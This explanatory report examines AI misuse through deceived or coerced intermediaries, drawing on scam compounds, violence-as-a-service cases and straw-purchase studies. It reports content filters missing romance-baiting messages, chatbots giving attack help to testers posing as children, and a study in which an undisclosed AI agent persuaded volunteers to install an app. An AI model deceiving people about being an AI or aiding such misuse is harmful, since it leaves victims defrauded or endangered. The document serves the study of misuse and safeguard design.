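# AI misuse through innocent intermediaries, and how refusals should handle it

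## What does it mean to misuse AI through an innocent person?

Misuse of an AI assistant means using it to help bring about harm. Developers train assistants to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud, and run systems that monitor for misuse. The person making a request is sometimes passing on what somebody else wants, though discussions of misuse usually picture one person who both wants to do harm and asks for help with it. A child may copy out questions from a stranger met in an online game, or a trafficked worker may have a daily quota of scam messages to write. The stranger and the worker's captors never appear in the conversation.

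There is little direct evidence about such requests. Gun dealers, banks and fraud investigators have dealt with similar arrangements for much longer, so a good deal of what anyone can say about AI relies on analogy with their experience.

### The parties and what they know

The *requester* is the person who types the request to the AI. The *beneficiary* is the party who instigated the request and would gain from the harmful result. An *intermediary* is a requester who acts for a hidden beneficiary, whether or not the requester knows it. A beneficiary can stay hidden even when the requester mentions them, as when a requester mentions a boyfriend but says nothing about his plans. Many beneficiaries also rely on *coaching*, telling an intermediary what to ask, what to say and how to answer questions.

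Intermediaries differ in how much they know, and the most useful scale for this comes from work on money laundering. A *money mule* moves the proceeds of crime for criminals, often by receiving money into a bank account and sending it on. *Money Mules*, a public notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), sorts mules into three groups. *Unwitting* mules do not know they are part of a crime, and generally believe they are helping a romantic partner or an employer. *Witting* mules ignore warning signs, and may keep opening accounts after bank staff have warned them. *Complicit* mules know their role, and some advertise their services or recruit others.

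The same scale works for people who relay requests to an AI system. The complicit intermediary is hardly a special case, since he is a user with bad intentions who has a partner. The unwitting and witting groups are the difficult ones, and the line between them isn't sharp. According to IC3, witting mules generally begin as unwitting ones. *Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK Home Office, likewise treats the categories as points on a spectrum that people move along as they learn more about what they are doing.

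Jeffreson and colleagues also found that professionals disagree about who counts as unwitting. Support organisations would include a mule who took a fee if she did not know where the money came from or that moving it was illegal. Police and bank staff put more weight on what she understood, and police said they treat anyone aged 17 or under as a victim. Interviews with eleven professionals are enough to show that this disagreement exists, but hardly enough to show how widespread it is. All nine mules interviewed were unwitting, so there is even less first-hand evidence about those who were not.

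### Coercion is a separate question

A *coerced intermediary* may know that the act is wrong but acts under threat, dependence or captivity. The trafficked worker, for example, knows that the scam messages are lies. Classifying intermediaries only by what they know would wrongly group him with the mule who advertises for customers.

People who know very little can also be coerced. IC3 describes exchange students and new immigrants who receive threatening emails, supposedly from Chinese government officials, demanding payment to prevent deportation. Someone who obeys such an email is both frightened and deceived. We therefore need a second dimension for how free the person is to stop, whatever they know.

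Jeffreson and colleagues found that recruiters moved from persuasion to threats when a mule hesitated. IC3 similarly warns that criminals may threaten mules and their families with violence if the mules stop. If that pattern is common, the threats start at about the time the mule begins to understand the scheme. From outside, a person who carries on after a warning because she wants the money then looks much like one who carries on because she is scared.

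### The innocent agent in criminal law

Under the legal doctrine of *innocent agency*, someone who deliberately causes an unknowing person to carry out the act of a crime is as guilty as if he had done it himself. In *Rex v Saunders and Archer* (1573), a man who wanted to kill his wife gave her a poisoned apple. She didn't know it was poisoned and gave it to their daughter, who died. The court held the husband guilty of murder and the wife innocent.

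In a later English case, *R v Michael* (1840), Catherine Michael wanted to kill her nine-month-old son. She gave the baby's nurse, Sarah Stephens, about an ounce of laudanum, a solution of opium, and told her to give him a teaspoonful each night as medicine. Stephens decided that he did not need medicine and left the bottle on a mantelpiece. Several days later, while she was out, her own five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a large dose, which killed him. This account comes from Lexplug's *People v. Acosta*, a case brief that covers *Michael* under the wrong title. Legum's *R. v. Michael 173 ER 867*, another brief, agrees on the main points.

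A jury convicted Michael of murder. The trial judge then asked a panel of senior judges whether she had "administered" the poison, given that her chosen helper never used it. They held unanimously that she had, because the boy who gave it was an unconscious agent and his act counted as hers. Michael had not chosen the boy, and neither brief records her giving him any instruction.

Stephens is the more instructive figure for AI. As far as the briefs show, she did not suspect the mother. She asked whether the baby needed the medicine and concluded that he did not, which stopped the plan for several days. But she left the bottle within someone else's reach. Similarly, a model that refuses one intermediary leaves the beneficiary free to find another.

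Under English law, an innocent agent must be below the age of criminal responsibility (ten in England), insane, or without the state of mind that the offence requires. An agent can lack the state of mind for a serious crime while knowing about a lesser one. Suppose a man hands a friend a gun, says it holds blanks, and urges the friend to frighten someone with it. If the gun is loaded and the victim dies, the man can be guilty of murder even though the friend is not. Many intermediaries probably have this kind of partial knowledge. A woman may believe she is sparing her boyfriend some paperwork when she is getting a gun for a man who is not legally allowed to own one.

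A person who acts under threats is not an innocent agent in this sense, because he understands what he is doing. He may have the defence of duress, which excuses most crimes but not murder. That defence requires a threat of death or serious injury, so it is much narrower than coercion as defined above. A woman who goes along with her boyfriend because he pays the rent is acting under dependence and could not use it.

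Unwitting people can still get into trouble in practice, despite the doctrine. A separate pandemic-era notice, IC3's *Money Mules: A Financial Crisis*, warns that mules face prison, fines or community service "even if unwitting". The doctrine is also limited as a guide for AI, because a court assigns blame after the event, with witnesses and a known result, while a model has to respond beforehand, with information from only one of the parties.

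### Most requests for someone else are harmless

People often ask for things on someone else's behalf. A parent asks about a child's rash. A carer asks which of her father's pills are dangerous together. An interpreter types out a tenant's questions word for word without knowing the background. Office assistants draft emails for their managers, and someone with no interest in cooking asks which knife to buy for a friend who loves it.

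None of these people is an intermediary as defined here, because nobody behind them stands to gain from a harmful result. But they resemble intermediaries because they use another person's words, cannot always answer a follow-up question, and in some cases ask about drugs or blades. A model that treated second-hand requests as suspect would mostly inconvenience carers, interpreters, and the people who depend on them.

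Three invented cases show what the harder requests look like.

A 13-year-old asks an assistant a string of questions about a dangerous device. The questions come from someone he met online, who says they are for a video. He pastes in several unchanged and does not understand some of the words.

A job seeker has found remote work handling payments, which she receives in her personal account and forwards as her employer directs. Her bank has asked about the transfers, and she wants help explaining them. This kind of job is a common lure. FDIC OIG's *public service alert money mules*, from the inspector general of the agency that insures US bank deposits, describes recruiters who offer job seekers convenient remote work as a "rebates or payments processor". She could easily be sincere. Jeffreson and colleagues report a 2024 poll that asked 2,233 UK adults about a fictional woman who takes a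 job as a "money transfer agent" and opens a personal account for it on her employer's instructions. Only 41% judged this illegal, while 30% thought it legal and 28% did not know.

The third requester asks how to buy a particular gun and mentions that her boyfriend chose it. Perhaps he knows about guns and helped her choose one for herself. Or he may want her to make a *straw purchase*, which means buying a gun from a dealer for someone else while claiming to be the actual buyer. If so, she might think of it as a favour, suspect that he cannot pass a background check, or be afraid to say no.

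The cases also differ in what the requester legitimately needs. The job seeker has to answer her bank whether or not her employer is what it claims to be. The woman is asking for information that a gun dealer would give any customer. The 13-year-old has no comparable need for details of the device, although he may well need an adult to know about his new friend.

### Why judging the requester's intent fails

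An obvious approach is to judge whether the requester means harm. Such a filter checks for hostility, stated plans, evasive answers and inconsistent stories. It has some chance of catching a person who plans the harm himself, because he has to invent an innocent purpose and may do it badly.

If the assistant asks the 13-year-old why he wants to know, he will say it is for a friend's video, and he believes it. Even a perfect lie detector would let him through, because the intention that matters belongs to the online contact, who deceived him before he spoke to the assistant. Coaching makes the problem worse, because an intermediary who knows about the misuse can also be coached to give consistent answers.

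The filter can also fail in the opposite direction. A job seeker who has just had an alarming letter from her bank may be vague and anxious, and may change her story as she works out what happened, all of which the filter would treat as signs of guilt.

A model can still examine the request, as Stephens did, and assess how much harm the answer could do in anybody's hands. It can also use *behavioural signals*, which are signs in what someone asks or does, such as reading out another person's instructions. *Profiling*, by contrast, means treating a person as riskier because of a trait such as age, sex, ethnicity, dialect or poverty. Profiling is tempting because IC3 itself lists the elderly, college-aged students and new immigrants among the groups that recruiters target, but a system meant to protect these groups could easily end up treating their members as suspects.

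### The range of responses, and how to describe errors

Refusal is only the far end of what an assistant can do. For the job seeker, the range runs roughly as follows.

| Response | What the job seeker would receive |
|---|---|
| Full help | A polished letter that presents the transfers as she describes them |
| Help with a warning | The same letter, with a note that jobs of this kind are often a cover for money laundering |
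| A question first | A request to say whose money it is and whether anyone told her what to tell the bank |
| Limited answer | Help understanding the bank's questions and setting out what she knows to be true, but no invented business reason for the transfers |
| Refusal with a way forward | No letter, but an explanation and advice on where to turn |
| Flat refusal | A statement that the assistant cannot help |

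A *limited answer* is a reply that serves the legitimate need and withholds the details that would enable harm. IC3 advises people to decline jobs that route company funds through a personal account, and advises anyone already involved to stop the transfers, keep the messages and receipts, and tell the bank and the police. An assistant could use this advice as the warning or the way forward. It can also combine several of these responses. Its developer can act outside the conversation through *account-level monitoring*, looking for patterns across many conversations or accounts.

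Any rule for choosing among these responses will make mistakes, and four terms help describe them. The *base rate* is the share of all requests, sales or accounts that are harmful. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful cases that a test flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that a test flags by mistake. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. A test can have high sensitivity and still have low precision if the base rate is low enough, because even a small fraction of parents, carers and gift buyers flagged by mistake may outnumber all the intermediaries.

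## What cases are known, and what part did AI play in them?

Trafficked scam workers are by far the best documented intermediaries. People who got out of scam compounds have described using chatbots there, and OpenAI has found what look like similar operations among its own users. Courts and police in Europe have also documented the online recruitment of teenagers for arson and murder, but mostly without mentioning chatbots.

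### Inside the scam compounds

Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) includes Duncan Okindo's account of his four months in KK Park, a guarded compound in Myanmar. Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan, says a local agency promised him a customer service job in Bangkok, and that kidnappers took him from the airport across the border to the compound. He worked in a room with hundreds of other forced labourers, many of whom used the free version of ChatGPT.

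Okindo targeted American real estate agents. He posed as a Texas cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean producer who had made money in cryptocurrency, and ChatGPT helped him sound American. When an agent asked about crypto or a local housing market, he copied the question into the chatbot and used the answer. The bosses wanted at least two agents a day to deposit money. Workers who missed their quotas could be beaten or shocked with electric batons.

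Reuters could not verify every detail of Okindo's story, but an anti-trafficking group that helped rescue him confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from compounds in 2025. His story resembled those of about a dozen other forced labourers Reuters had interviewed. Two Burmese men separately described using ChatGPT in other compounds.

Okindo was a coerced intermediary, since he knew he was deceiving people and the money went to his captors. But much of what he typed would have looked ordinary. For example, someone who asks about house prices in Alabama is usually just thinking of moving there.

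Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. They studied romance-baiting, in which scammers spend weeks building a friendship or romance before steering the victim to a fake investment site. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included team leaders, smugglers and money launderers.

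The team only started asking about AI in late 2024. All 34 insiders interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Operators were told to reach it through a VPN, which hides a user's location, and to avoid Chinese models because the bosses feared government surveillance. They used it to polish rough drafts, translate messages, and draft replies to victims based on pasted chat histories. Some managers also handed out collections of prompts that had worked well.

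These operators closely fit the definition of an intermediary, because somebody else chose the tool, set the task and sometimes wrote the prompt. But Gressel and colleagues found people through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so their sample leaves out anyone still captive. Not all the insiders in the later interviews were forced labourers, since one of those quoted was a syndicate's own AI specialist.

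The paper's headline figure, that 87% of scam labour consists of routine conversation, is a share of the staff in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, not of the interviewees. The team mapped the division using insiders' accounts, floor plans sketched by trafficking victims, and staffing data. It found that 87% of the staff made first contact with scam victims and built up their trust. The other 13% were the upper management, who extracted the money, laundered it and ran the technology. Other compounds may divide the work differently.

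### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes how the company banned a network of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Cambodia, probably in or near the city of Poipet. OpenAI's investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp.

The network ran several kinds of scam at once. Some users built dating personas and then introduced cryptocurrency or gold investments. Others offered fake gambling bonuses, or posed as police and demanded fines for serious crimes. They used ChatGPT to create the personas, write and translate messages, and produce images of forged passports and legal notices. OpenAI thought the scammers might have interacted with hundreds of targets, judging by their own messages.

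There were also signs of forced labour. Users kept records of employees' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines. They translated discussions about visa overstays and work permits, and made advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, meals and visas. Users thus involved ChatGPT in recruiting workers as well as in the work itself. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention, escape attempts, and the criminal liability of people trafficked into scamming.

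OpenAI wrote that it "cannot independently determine the circumstances of every individual involved". This is a serious limit, because most of these signs seem to come from supervisors. A ledger of debts suggests that somebody in the operation is in debt bondage, but it doesn't show whether that person is the one translating love letters on another account. OpenAI banned the whole network, so any forced workers lost access along with their bosses.

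The same ambiguity appears in OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025). One centre, highly likely in Myanmar, used the company's models to draw up schedules and to assign desks and dormitory places. Some of its operators also asked about the criminal penalties for people caught running online scams. Those questions could have come from frightened captives or from managers assessing their own risk.

Two earlier cases suggest that the requests are usually mundane. In OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025), the users mainly translated short chat messages between Chinese and Japanese or English, sometimes asking for a reply in the voice of a flirty young woman. In OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025), they mostly translated between Urdu and English for a fake job that required recruits to pay a fee before they could withdraw their earnings. OpenAI reported no signs of forced labour among the users in either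 case, but this doesn't rule it out, since a worker who only translates messages has little reason to mention it.

### Could a filter have caught the messages?

Gressel and colleagues tested three content filters that companies offer to developers: OpenAI's Moderation API, Google's Perspective and Meta's Llama Guard 3. They ran each filter on 250 romance-baiting dialogues that they had generated with GPT-4.1, covering first contact and trust-building. Human experts reviewed 40% of the dialogues for realism.

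| Filter | Romance-baiting dialogues flagged | Tax-scam dialogues flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 18.8% | 0% |
| Google's Perspective | 1.6% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.0% | 97.6% |

The filters flagged romance-baiting dialogues only for the wrong reasons. In one, the OpenAI filter classed a friendly joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. The team therefore put the true detection rate at zero. Llama Guard did detect tax scams, which rely on threats and urgency. This suggests that the filters miss romance-baiting because it is friendly, rather than because they miss fraud in general.

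The test is a bit unfair to two of the filters, because OpenAI and Google designed them to find toxic language, not fraud. It also didn't measure how often ChatGPT itself refuses such requests, or what investigators can find once another company gives them a lead, as WhatsApp did with the Poipet network. But it does show that reading friendly messages one at a time reveals very little about who is behind them.

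Scam syndicates may also stop using coerced typists. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to automating the conversations, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to models. To test automation, the researchers had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, without telling them that one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46% and the human partners 18%. The human partners had only six hours of training, so experienced scammers would presumably do better, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. If syndicates do automate this work, they will operate the model directly. This would be ordinary misuse, with no intermediary for the model to question or protect.

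### Teenagers hired for sabotage and violence

European police use the term *violence-as-a-service* for attacks that criminals pay others to carry out. *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service* (Riehle, 2025) explains that the perpetrators are often young people whom organisers recruit and instruct online, which keeps the organisers at a safe distance. Europol, the EU's police agency, launched a task force called GRIMM against the practice in April 2025. The task force led to 280 arrests in its first year, according to *Europol task force nets 280 arrests* (Associated Press, 2026).

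TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network* breaks down the first 193 arrests into 84 recruiters, 63 perpetrators, 40 enablers and only six instigators. There are presumably fewer instigators to begin with, but they are probably also harder to catch.

States are among the customers. Russia and Iran have long used proxies in Europe, but *Teenagers enlisted as agents of mayhem by Russia and Iran* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the targeting of minors is new. Three court cases give a better idea of how the recruitment works.

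The first case is that of Johannes Natland, a Norwegian who worked part time in a pizza restaurant. *Norwegian teen sentenced to 20 years in prison for plotting murder* (Pylas, 2026) reports that the Foxtrot Network, a Swedish crime group, recruited him while he was playing an online game. He agreed to shoot somebody in Britain for 25,000 euros. The person who hired him, known as "Generalen", was 17. British police arrested Natland with two guns at a hotel in Huddersfield, two days after he arrived. In October 2026, a London court jailed him, then 19, for 20 years. Prosecutors said that Foxtrot's clients include the Iranian state (Reuters, *Norwegian teen jailed for 20 years for UK murder plot*, 2026).

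Natland said he had not wanted to go through with it, but the judge was sure he would have. He was complicit in the sense used here, even though he did not know who the target was. Neither news report mentions a chatbot.

The second case is an arson attack in March 2024 on an East London warehouse that handled aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation under state control, commissioned it through the messaging app Telegram. According to the Central Criminal Court's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025), Earl dealt with the Wagner contacts and knew whom he was helping. He offered the job to Jake Reeves, who recruited a friend, who brought in two more men. The prosecution accepted that Reeves and the three others did not learn the purpose of the fire until afterwards. All six defendants in the case were under 25, and three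 were under 21 at the time of their offences.

The arsonists were not innocent, since they knew they were burning down a warehouse and that there were flats nearby. But they didn't know about the terrorist purpose, and such partial knowledge makes intermediaries difficult to classify. The judge held that this purpose could still make their offence more serious. She compared them to a burglar who is paid to steal a locked case and takes the risk that it contains somebody's vital medicine.

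Whether AI was involved depends on whether one of Earl's contacts was a chatbot. *Ringleader behind arson attack and kidnap plot was ‘groomed’ by Russian chatbot*, a press report reposted by MCAC, says the court heard that a Wagner-run chatbot had groomed him. The judge's remarks, however, describe "Privet Bot" as one of two Telegram profiles or handles. This contact asked Earl to find like-minded people and insisted on approving the next fire in advance. It could easily have been a person using an account with "Bot" in its name, and the remarks do not mention a language model. Even if there was one, it was helping the recruiter, and nothing suggests that the recruits consulted a chatbot.

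AI may have had a similar role in the third case. *Teenager convicted of terror offences after being encouraged by Russian extremists* (Stevens, 2026) describes a 15-year-old in northern England whom extremists recruited through a Telegram bot that sent him daily messages urging an attack on a synagogue. Prosecutors said that Russian speakers sent the messages and that AI may have generated them. The boy also had violent wishes of his own, so he was not simply a tool. *Schoolboy groomed online by Russian after joining far right group* (Radio Royal) reports that he had joined far-right groups on Telegram as early as 2023 and wrote in his journal about wanting to hurt people at his school.

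The wider statistics are hard to interpret because they combine people who radicalised themselves with people acting for somebody else. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) reports that 130 of the 486 people arrested for terrorism-related offences in 2025 were 18 or younger, and the youngest was 12. Europol warns that proxies may be unaware of the strategic aims they serve, and that those who use them may treat them as expendable. It also reports that terrorists and violent extremists have used chatbots for recruitment and AI applications for preliminary research on attacks, but those findings cover extremists in general, not hired teenagers specifically.

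### Has anyone told a child to ask a chatbot?

There appears to be no public case in which a handler told a child, or a recruit for violence, to question a chatbot. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened. News reports of trials rarely cover a defendant's chatbot history, and handlers tell recruits to delete their messages. In the warehouse case, Earl told one contact to do this, and police never recovered much of their correspondence.

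The documented route is therefore the one in the scam compounds, where bosses make captive workers use a chatbot and tell them what to produce. Terrorism offers a looser parallel. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, cites Cambridge research based on interviews with militants from Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group. That research found that jihadist groups give their regional affiliates training and guidelines on generative AI. Those affiliates are complicit, though, so they are a poor model for a deceived child.

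A recruit could plausibly turn to a chatbot on his own initiative for help with a job somebody else has given him. A money mule who asks for help answering her bank would be one example. In violent plots, handlers are known to hire teenagers remotely, and attackers are known to use chatbots. ICCT has identified at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. But there is no known case of a violent plot in which the person using the chatbot was working for a hidden handler.

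Chatbots have also helped people posing as young attackers. The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026) covers a test in which researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-old boys. Eight of ten chatbots gave help, such as advice on targets and weapons, in more than half of their responses. In a separate test, the watchdog Tech Against Terrorism sent more than 2,300 requests to 27 models and got usable information for 32% of the requests, according to the German broadcaster DW. Both tests concern people planning attacks themselves. A coached child might sound more innocent and so be more likely to get an answer, but neither test measured that.

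Some people fear that a stranger could coach a child to extract dangerous information from a chatbot and report back, but so far no such case is known. One reason for doubt is that the stranger could ask the chatbot himself instead of relying on a 13-year-old to copy out technical questions correctly. He might involve the child because the provider has banned his accounts, because he wants the record to point to somebody else, or because he expects a child's innocent story to get a better answer. These reasons are all plausible, but weaker than the one in the compounds, where somebody has to keep up thousands of conversations.

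This difference affects what safeguards need to look for. The feared case involves a few questions that a model can recognise as dangerous without knowing who sent them. The documented case involves many translations and friendly replies, almost all of which would be harmless from anyone else, so a policy designed around the child and the stranger would do very little about the compounds.

### People who use chatbots to check for scams

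Many people also use chatbots to protect themselves from scams. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to run them, and that they made millions of these checks each month. The company also reported that, for every scam operation it described, it had seen ChatGPT correctly identify the scam for someone and give safety advice.

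The estimate deserves some caution because OpenAI published no method and gave only the top of the range, "up to" three. The company can count only the scam use it recognises, and a lot of scam use is translation and small talk. Any that it missed would make the true ratio lower. It is also unclear whether the ratio compares messages, conversations or users. Even an accurate ratio would not show that the benefits outweigh the harm, since one operator with a good script can defraud many people, while a check for a scam usually protects one.

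Even a rough ratio matters for refusals, because scammers and their targets paste in the same material. A compound worker may ask a model to polish a message, and the target may later ask whether that message is genuine. If a filter flagged every conversation containing scam text, and the three-to-one ratio held for those conversations, one flagged conversation in four would belong to a scammer. The other three would belong to people trying to avoid being scammed.

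## What do studies of gun sales show about spotting straw buyers?

American gun dealers face much the same difficulty as a filter that reads scam text, because a straw buyer and an ordinary customer ask for the same gun and fill in the same form. The federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which regulates dealers, opened nearly 10,000 gun trafficking investigations between 2017 and 2021. *How One ATF Proposal Could Supercharge Straw Purchasing* (Parsons, 2026), an article for the gun-control group Everytown, reports that 40% of them involved straw purchasing.

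### The rule and the gap in it

A sale by a licensed dealer starts with federal Form 4473. The dealer describes the gun, and the buyer gives personal details and answers questions about convictions and anything else that would bar them from owning one. If the answers raise no problem, the dealer contacts the FBI's background-check system or a state equivalent. About 91% of these checks get an instant response, according to a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2026). If police later recover the gun, ATF can use the form to identify the buyer.

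The background check covers only the person at the counter. A man with a felony conviction can send his girlfriend to buy the gun, and nobody will look up his record. The law therefore relies on her to be honest about whom the gun is for. She must state on the form whether she is the "actual transferee/buyer" and certify that she knows falsely answering yes is a felony.

Buying a gun as a genuine gift is legal, and ATF's *Firearms Transactions and Straw Purchases* (2026) explains that the giver counts as the actual buyer. A gift is not genuine if the recipient gave money or anything else of value for it, or if the law bars the recipient from having a gun. In the form's examples, Mr Brown can use his own money to buy a gun for Mr Black, but Mr Jones is not the actual buyer if he buys one for Mr Smith with Mr Smith's money. A dealer who sees only Mr Brown or Mr Jones may have no way to tell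 whether he is the actual buyer.

Until 1994, ATF counted a sale as a straw purchase only if the real buyer could not legally have a gun. It then adopted a broader reading, which the Supreme Court upheld 5–4 in *Abramski v. United States* (2014). Bruce Abramski had bought a handgun for his uncle while stating that he was the actual buyer. JURIST's *Supreme Court upholds strict enforcement of gun ‘straw purchaser’ ban* (2014) reports that the uncle had sent him a cheque beforehand and that both men were lawful gun owners. The Court held that the false statement was still a crime. Such statements prevent a check on the real buyer and make guns harder to trace.

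The offence in *Abramski* is hiding the real buyer, whether or not that person is dangerous. The dealer therefore doesn't have to judge the real buyer's character, but a perfect detector of straw purchases would catch some harmless ones.

In 2022 Congress made straw purchasing a crime in its own right. The offence covers anyone who buys a gun for someone they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, cannot legally have it or plans to use it in a serious crime. It applies to both private and dealer sales. The maximum sentence is 15 years, or 25 if somebody uses the gun in a felony, terrorism or drug trafficking. The law covers witting and complicit buyers, as defined earlier, but not a buyer who had no reason to suspect anything.

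ATF proposed two relevant changes in May 2026. One would create an exception for spouses who live at the same address and can both legally own guns, so either could pay and either could fill in the form. ATF argues that it should not "micromanage family affairs". Parsons objects that dealers would not have to verify the marriage, the address or the other spouse's eligibility, and that straw purchases by couples shopping together are among the easiest to recognise. The exception was still a proposal when Parsons wrote in September.

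The other change would rewrite the form so that buyers have to say whether they are making a "straw purchase", instead of whether they are the actual buyer. American Rifleman's *ATF Proposes Changes to Form 4473* welcomes this as a long-overdue clarification, while Everytown (2026) argued in a formal comment that ATF's changes would make straw purchasers harder to prosecute. The same proposal would let dealers ship guns to the homes of in-state buyers after verifying their identity. Some dealers would then never meet the buyer, so most of the warning signs they learn would be useless.

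### Warning signs that nobody has validated

Since 2000, ATF and the gun industry's trade association have run a campaign that teaches dealers to recognise straw buyers and warns the public about the penalties. Its web page, ATF's *Don't Lie for the Other Guy*, lists four signs:

- one person chooses the gun and another pays
- the buyer seems unfamiliar with the gun
- somebody else is directing or coaching the buyer
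- the buyer is reluctant to complete the paperwork

An earlier version of the ATF page also lists as a warning sign a buyer who is in contact with someone by phone during the purchase. Dave Bean, a Minnesota dealer interviewed for CBS News' *How is a gun retailer supposed to stop straw purchases?*, looks mainly for nervousness. He also watches for customers who bring a picture of the gun but know little about it. In the end he trusts his instincts, and thinks he turns away at least one buyer a month.

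These signs are plausible, but there appears to be no study of how often they occur in straw purchases compared with honest ones. A woman buying her first gun for protection may well be nervous, know little about guns, and bring a friend who knows more. Without a count of customers like her, nobody can say how many of the people Bean turns away are straw buyers.

Philadelphia's lawsuit against three gun shops produced something close to a measure of sensitivity. *Expert Report by Daniel W. Webster, ScD, MPH* (Webster, 2025) covers two of the shops and describes 27 straw purchasers whom prosecutors charged over purchases there, 19 at one and eight at the other. A former ATF agent checked the shops' records of these sales for signs such as bulk purchases, near-identical guns, cash payments, errors on forms and suspicious behaviour. In 11 of the 27 cases, he found signs that staff noticed or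 should have noticed.

Those 11 customers bought 78 of the 114 guns, or about seven each. The other 16 bought just over two each. The signs therefore seem to work better for bulk buyers than for someone who buys one gun for a boyfriend. The figure of 11 in 27 may be too high for ordinary use, since the agent was working for the city and knew that prosecutors had charged every one of these buyers. It could also be too low, because paperwork leaves out some of what staff could have seen in the shop. The exercise included no honest customers, so it provides no false-positive rate.

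Even when staff recognise the signs, they may act too late. Parsons describes a married couple in Ohio who redeemed a pawned pistol and later bought a shotgun from the same pawnshop. The wife filled in the form each time, and video showed her handing the gun to her husband before they drove off in separate cars. An employee reported them a week after the second sale, and ATF found that the husband had a robbery conviction. In a West Virginia case from Vital City's *She Buys It, He Fires It*, a woman bought six handguns in a week with her brother beside her. The shop called ATF the day after the last purchase, and one of the guns turned up in a New York shooting three months later.

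Researchers have also linked buyers' sex to the chance that police later recover their guns, but using that link to screen customers would be profiling.

### Testing the dealers

In *Buying a handgun for someone else* (2003), Sorenson and Vittes tested whether handgun dealers would refuse a customer who said the gun was for somebody else. They had interviewers phone 120 dealers, six in each of 20 large US cities, and randomly assigned each dealer a male or female caller and one of three stories.

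| Caller's story | Dealers willing to sell |
|---|---|
| The handgun is for the caller | 87.5% |
| It is a gift for a girlfriend or boyfriend | 70.8% |
| A girlfriend or boyfriend "needs" it | 52.5% (21 of 40) |

Because the assignment was random, the stories probably account for much of the difference. Dealers became more cautious when the request sounded like a straw purchase, but about half would still have gone ahead. When callers told 20 dealers outright that the partner was not allowed to buy a gun, four still agreed.

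Giving a gun as a gift is generally legal, yet fewer dealers were willing to sell to a caller buying a gift than to one buying for herself. The groups were small, so this gap could be due to chance. If it is real, some honest customers would have had a better chance of buying the gun if they hadn't said it was a gift.

In 2005, two women called handgun retailers in California. Each said her boyfriend knew which gun he wanted and had asked her to buy it for him. Of the 149 retailers who responded, 30 agreed and 104 refused outright. Fourteen of the 30 warned the caller she would be responsible for whatever her boyfriend did with the gun. Nine other retailers nominally refused, but either gave the caller information that would help her complete the purchase or said they would ignore what she had told them if she came to the shop.

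Retailers' answers depended heavily on who was calling. One woman's odds of getting a yes were about a quarter of the other's, although both followed the same script. The woman with the lower odds was a few years younger and had a higher voice, so retailers may have taken her for a very young buyer.

More surprisingly, the retailers who agreed were no more likely than the others to have sold guns that police later traced. The most likely explanation is that the story was ambiguous, and many retailers thought the gun was a gift even though the callers denied this when asked. If so, some of the 30 misunderstood a customer rather than agreed to a crime.

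In both studies, callers volunteered that the gun was for someone else, which a real straw buyer would hide. The studies therefore measured dealers' willingness to sell to a straw buyer, not their ability to detect one. When callers said the gun was for themselves, as a coached straw buyer would, seven in eight dealers in Sorenson and Vittes's study were willing to sell.

Dealers' reports give some idea of how often they notice attempted straw purchases. Garen Wintemute, a professor of emergency medicine, surveyed retailers who sold at least 50 guns a year. Of these, 67.3% said they had encountered an attempt in the past year, according to the university press release *Gun retailers take a hard line on illegal firearm sales, survey finds*. They reported 2,051 attempts, from which Wintemute estimated nearly 34,000 across the 9,720 retailers eligible for the survey.

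The release gives the number of retailers surveyed as 1,601, but the estimate is consistent only with about 590 of them having answered. Retailers who take straw purchases seriously may have been more likely to reply. The survey also leaves out straw buyers whom retailers failed to notice, and their number matters most for judging how well retailers detect straw buyers.

The retailers said they generally refused these sales, and according to the release, they alerted the police or other retailers in 75% of cases. In the other 25%, a refused buyer could presumably try another shop without anyone there knowing about the refusal.

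### Stings, lawsuits and store policies

Several cities have tried to make gun dealers more careful by sending undercover investigators to stage obvious straw purchases, then suing or prosecuting the dealers who made the sale. Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers*, studied this approach in Chicago, Detroit and Gary, Indiana. They counted guns that police recovered in crimes within a year of sale, and checked whether the trend changed after the stings. Such a short time between sale and crime is a common indicator of straw purchasing, though some of these guns will have been stolen or used by the original buyer.

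Webster's expert report summarises two further evaluations. In Milwaukee, the press reported that one store had more crime guns traced to it than any other dealer in the country. Within days, its owners stopped selling the cheap handguns that criminals favoured. In New York, the city sent investigators to out-of-state dealers whose guns were repeatedly linked to crimes there. Most of the roughly 45 dealers in one round refused to sell, according to Fox News (2015). In all, 24 dealers who failed the test settled with the city and accepted sales rules under a court-appointed monitor. Webster obtained sales records from ten of them.

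| Intervention | What the researchers measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Stings and lawsuits, Chicago | Crime guns recovered within a year of sale | Down 46% (95% confidence interval 31% to 59%) |
| Stings and lawsuits, Detroit | The same | Gradual fall |
| Stings and lawsuits, Gary | The same | No significant change |
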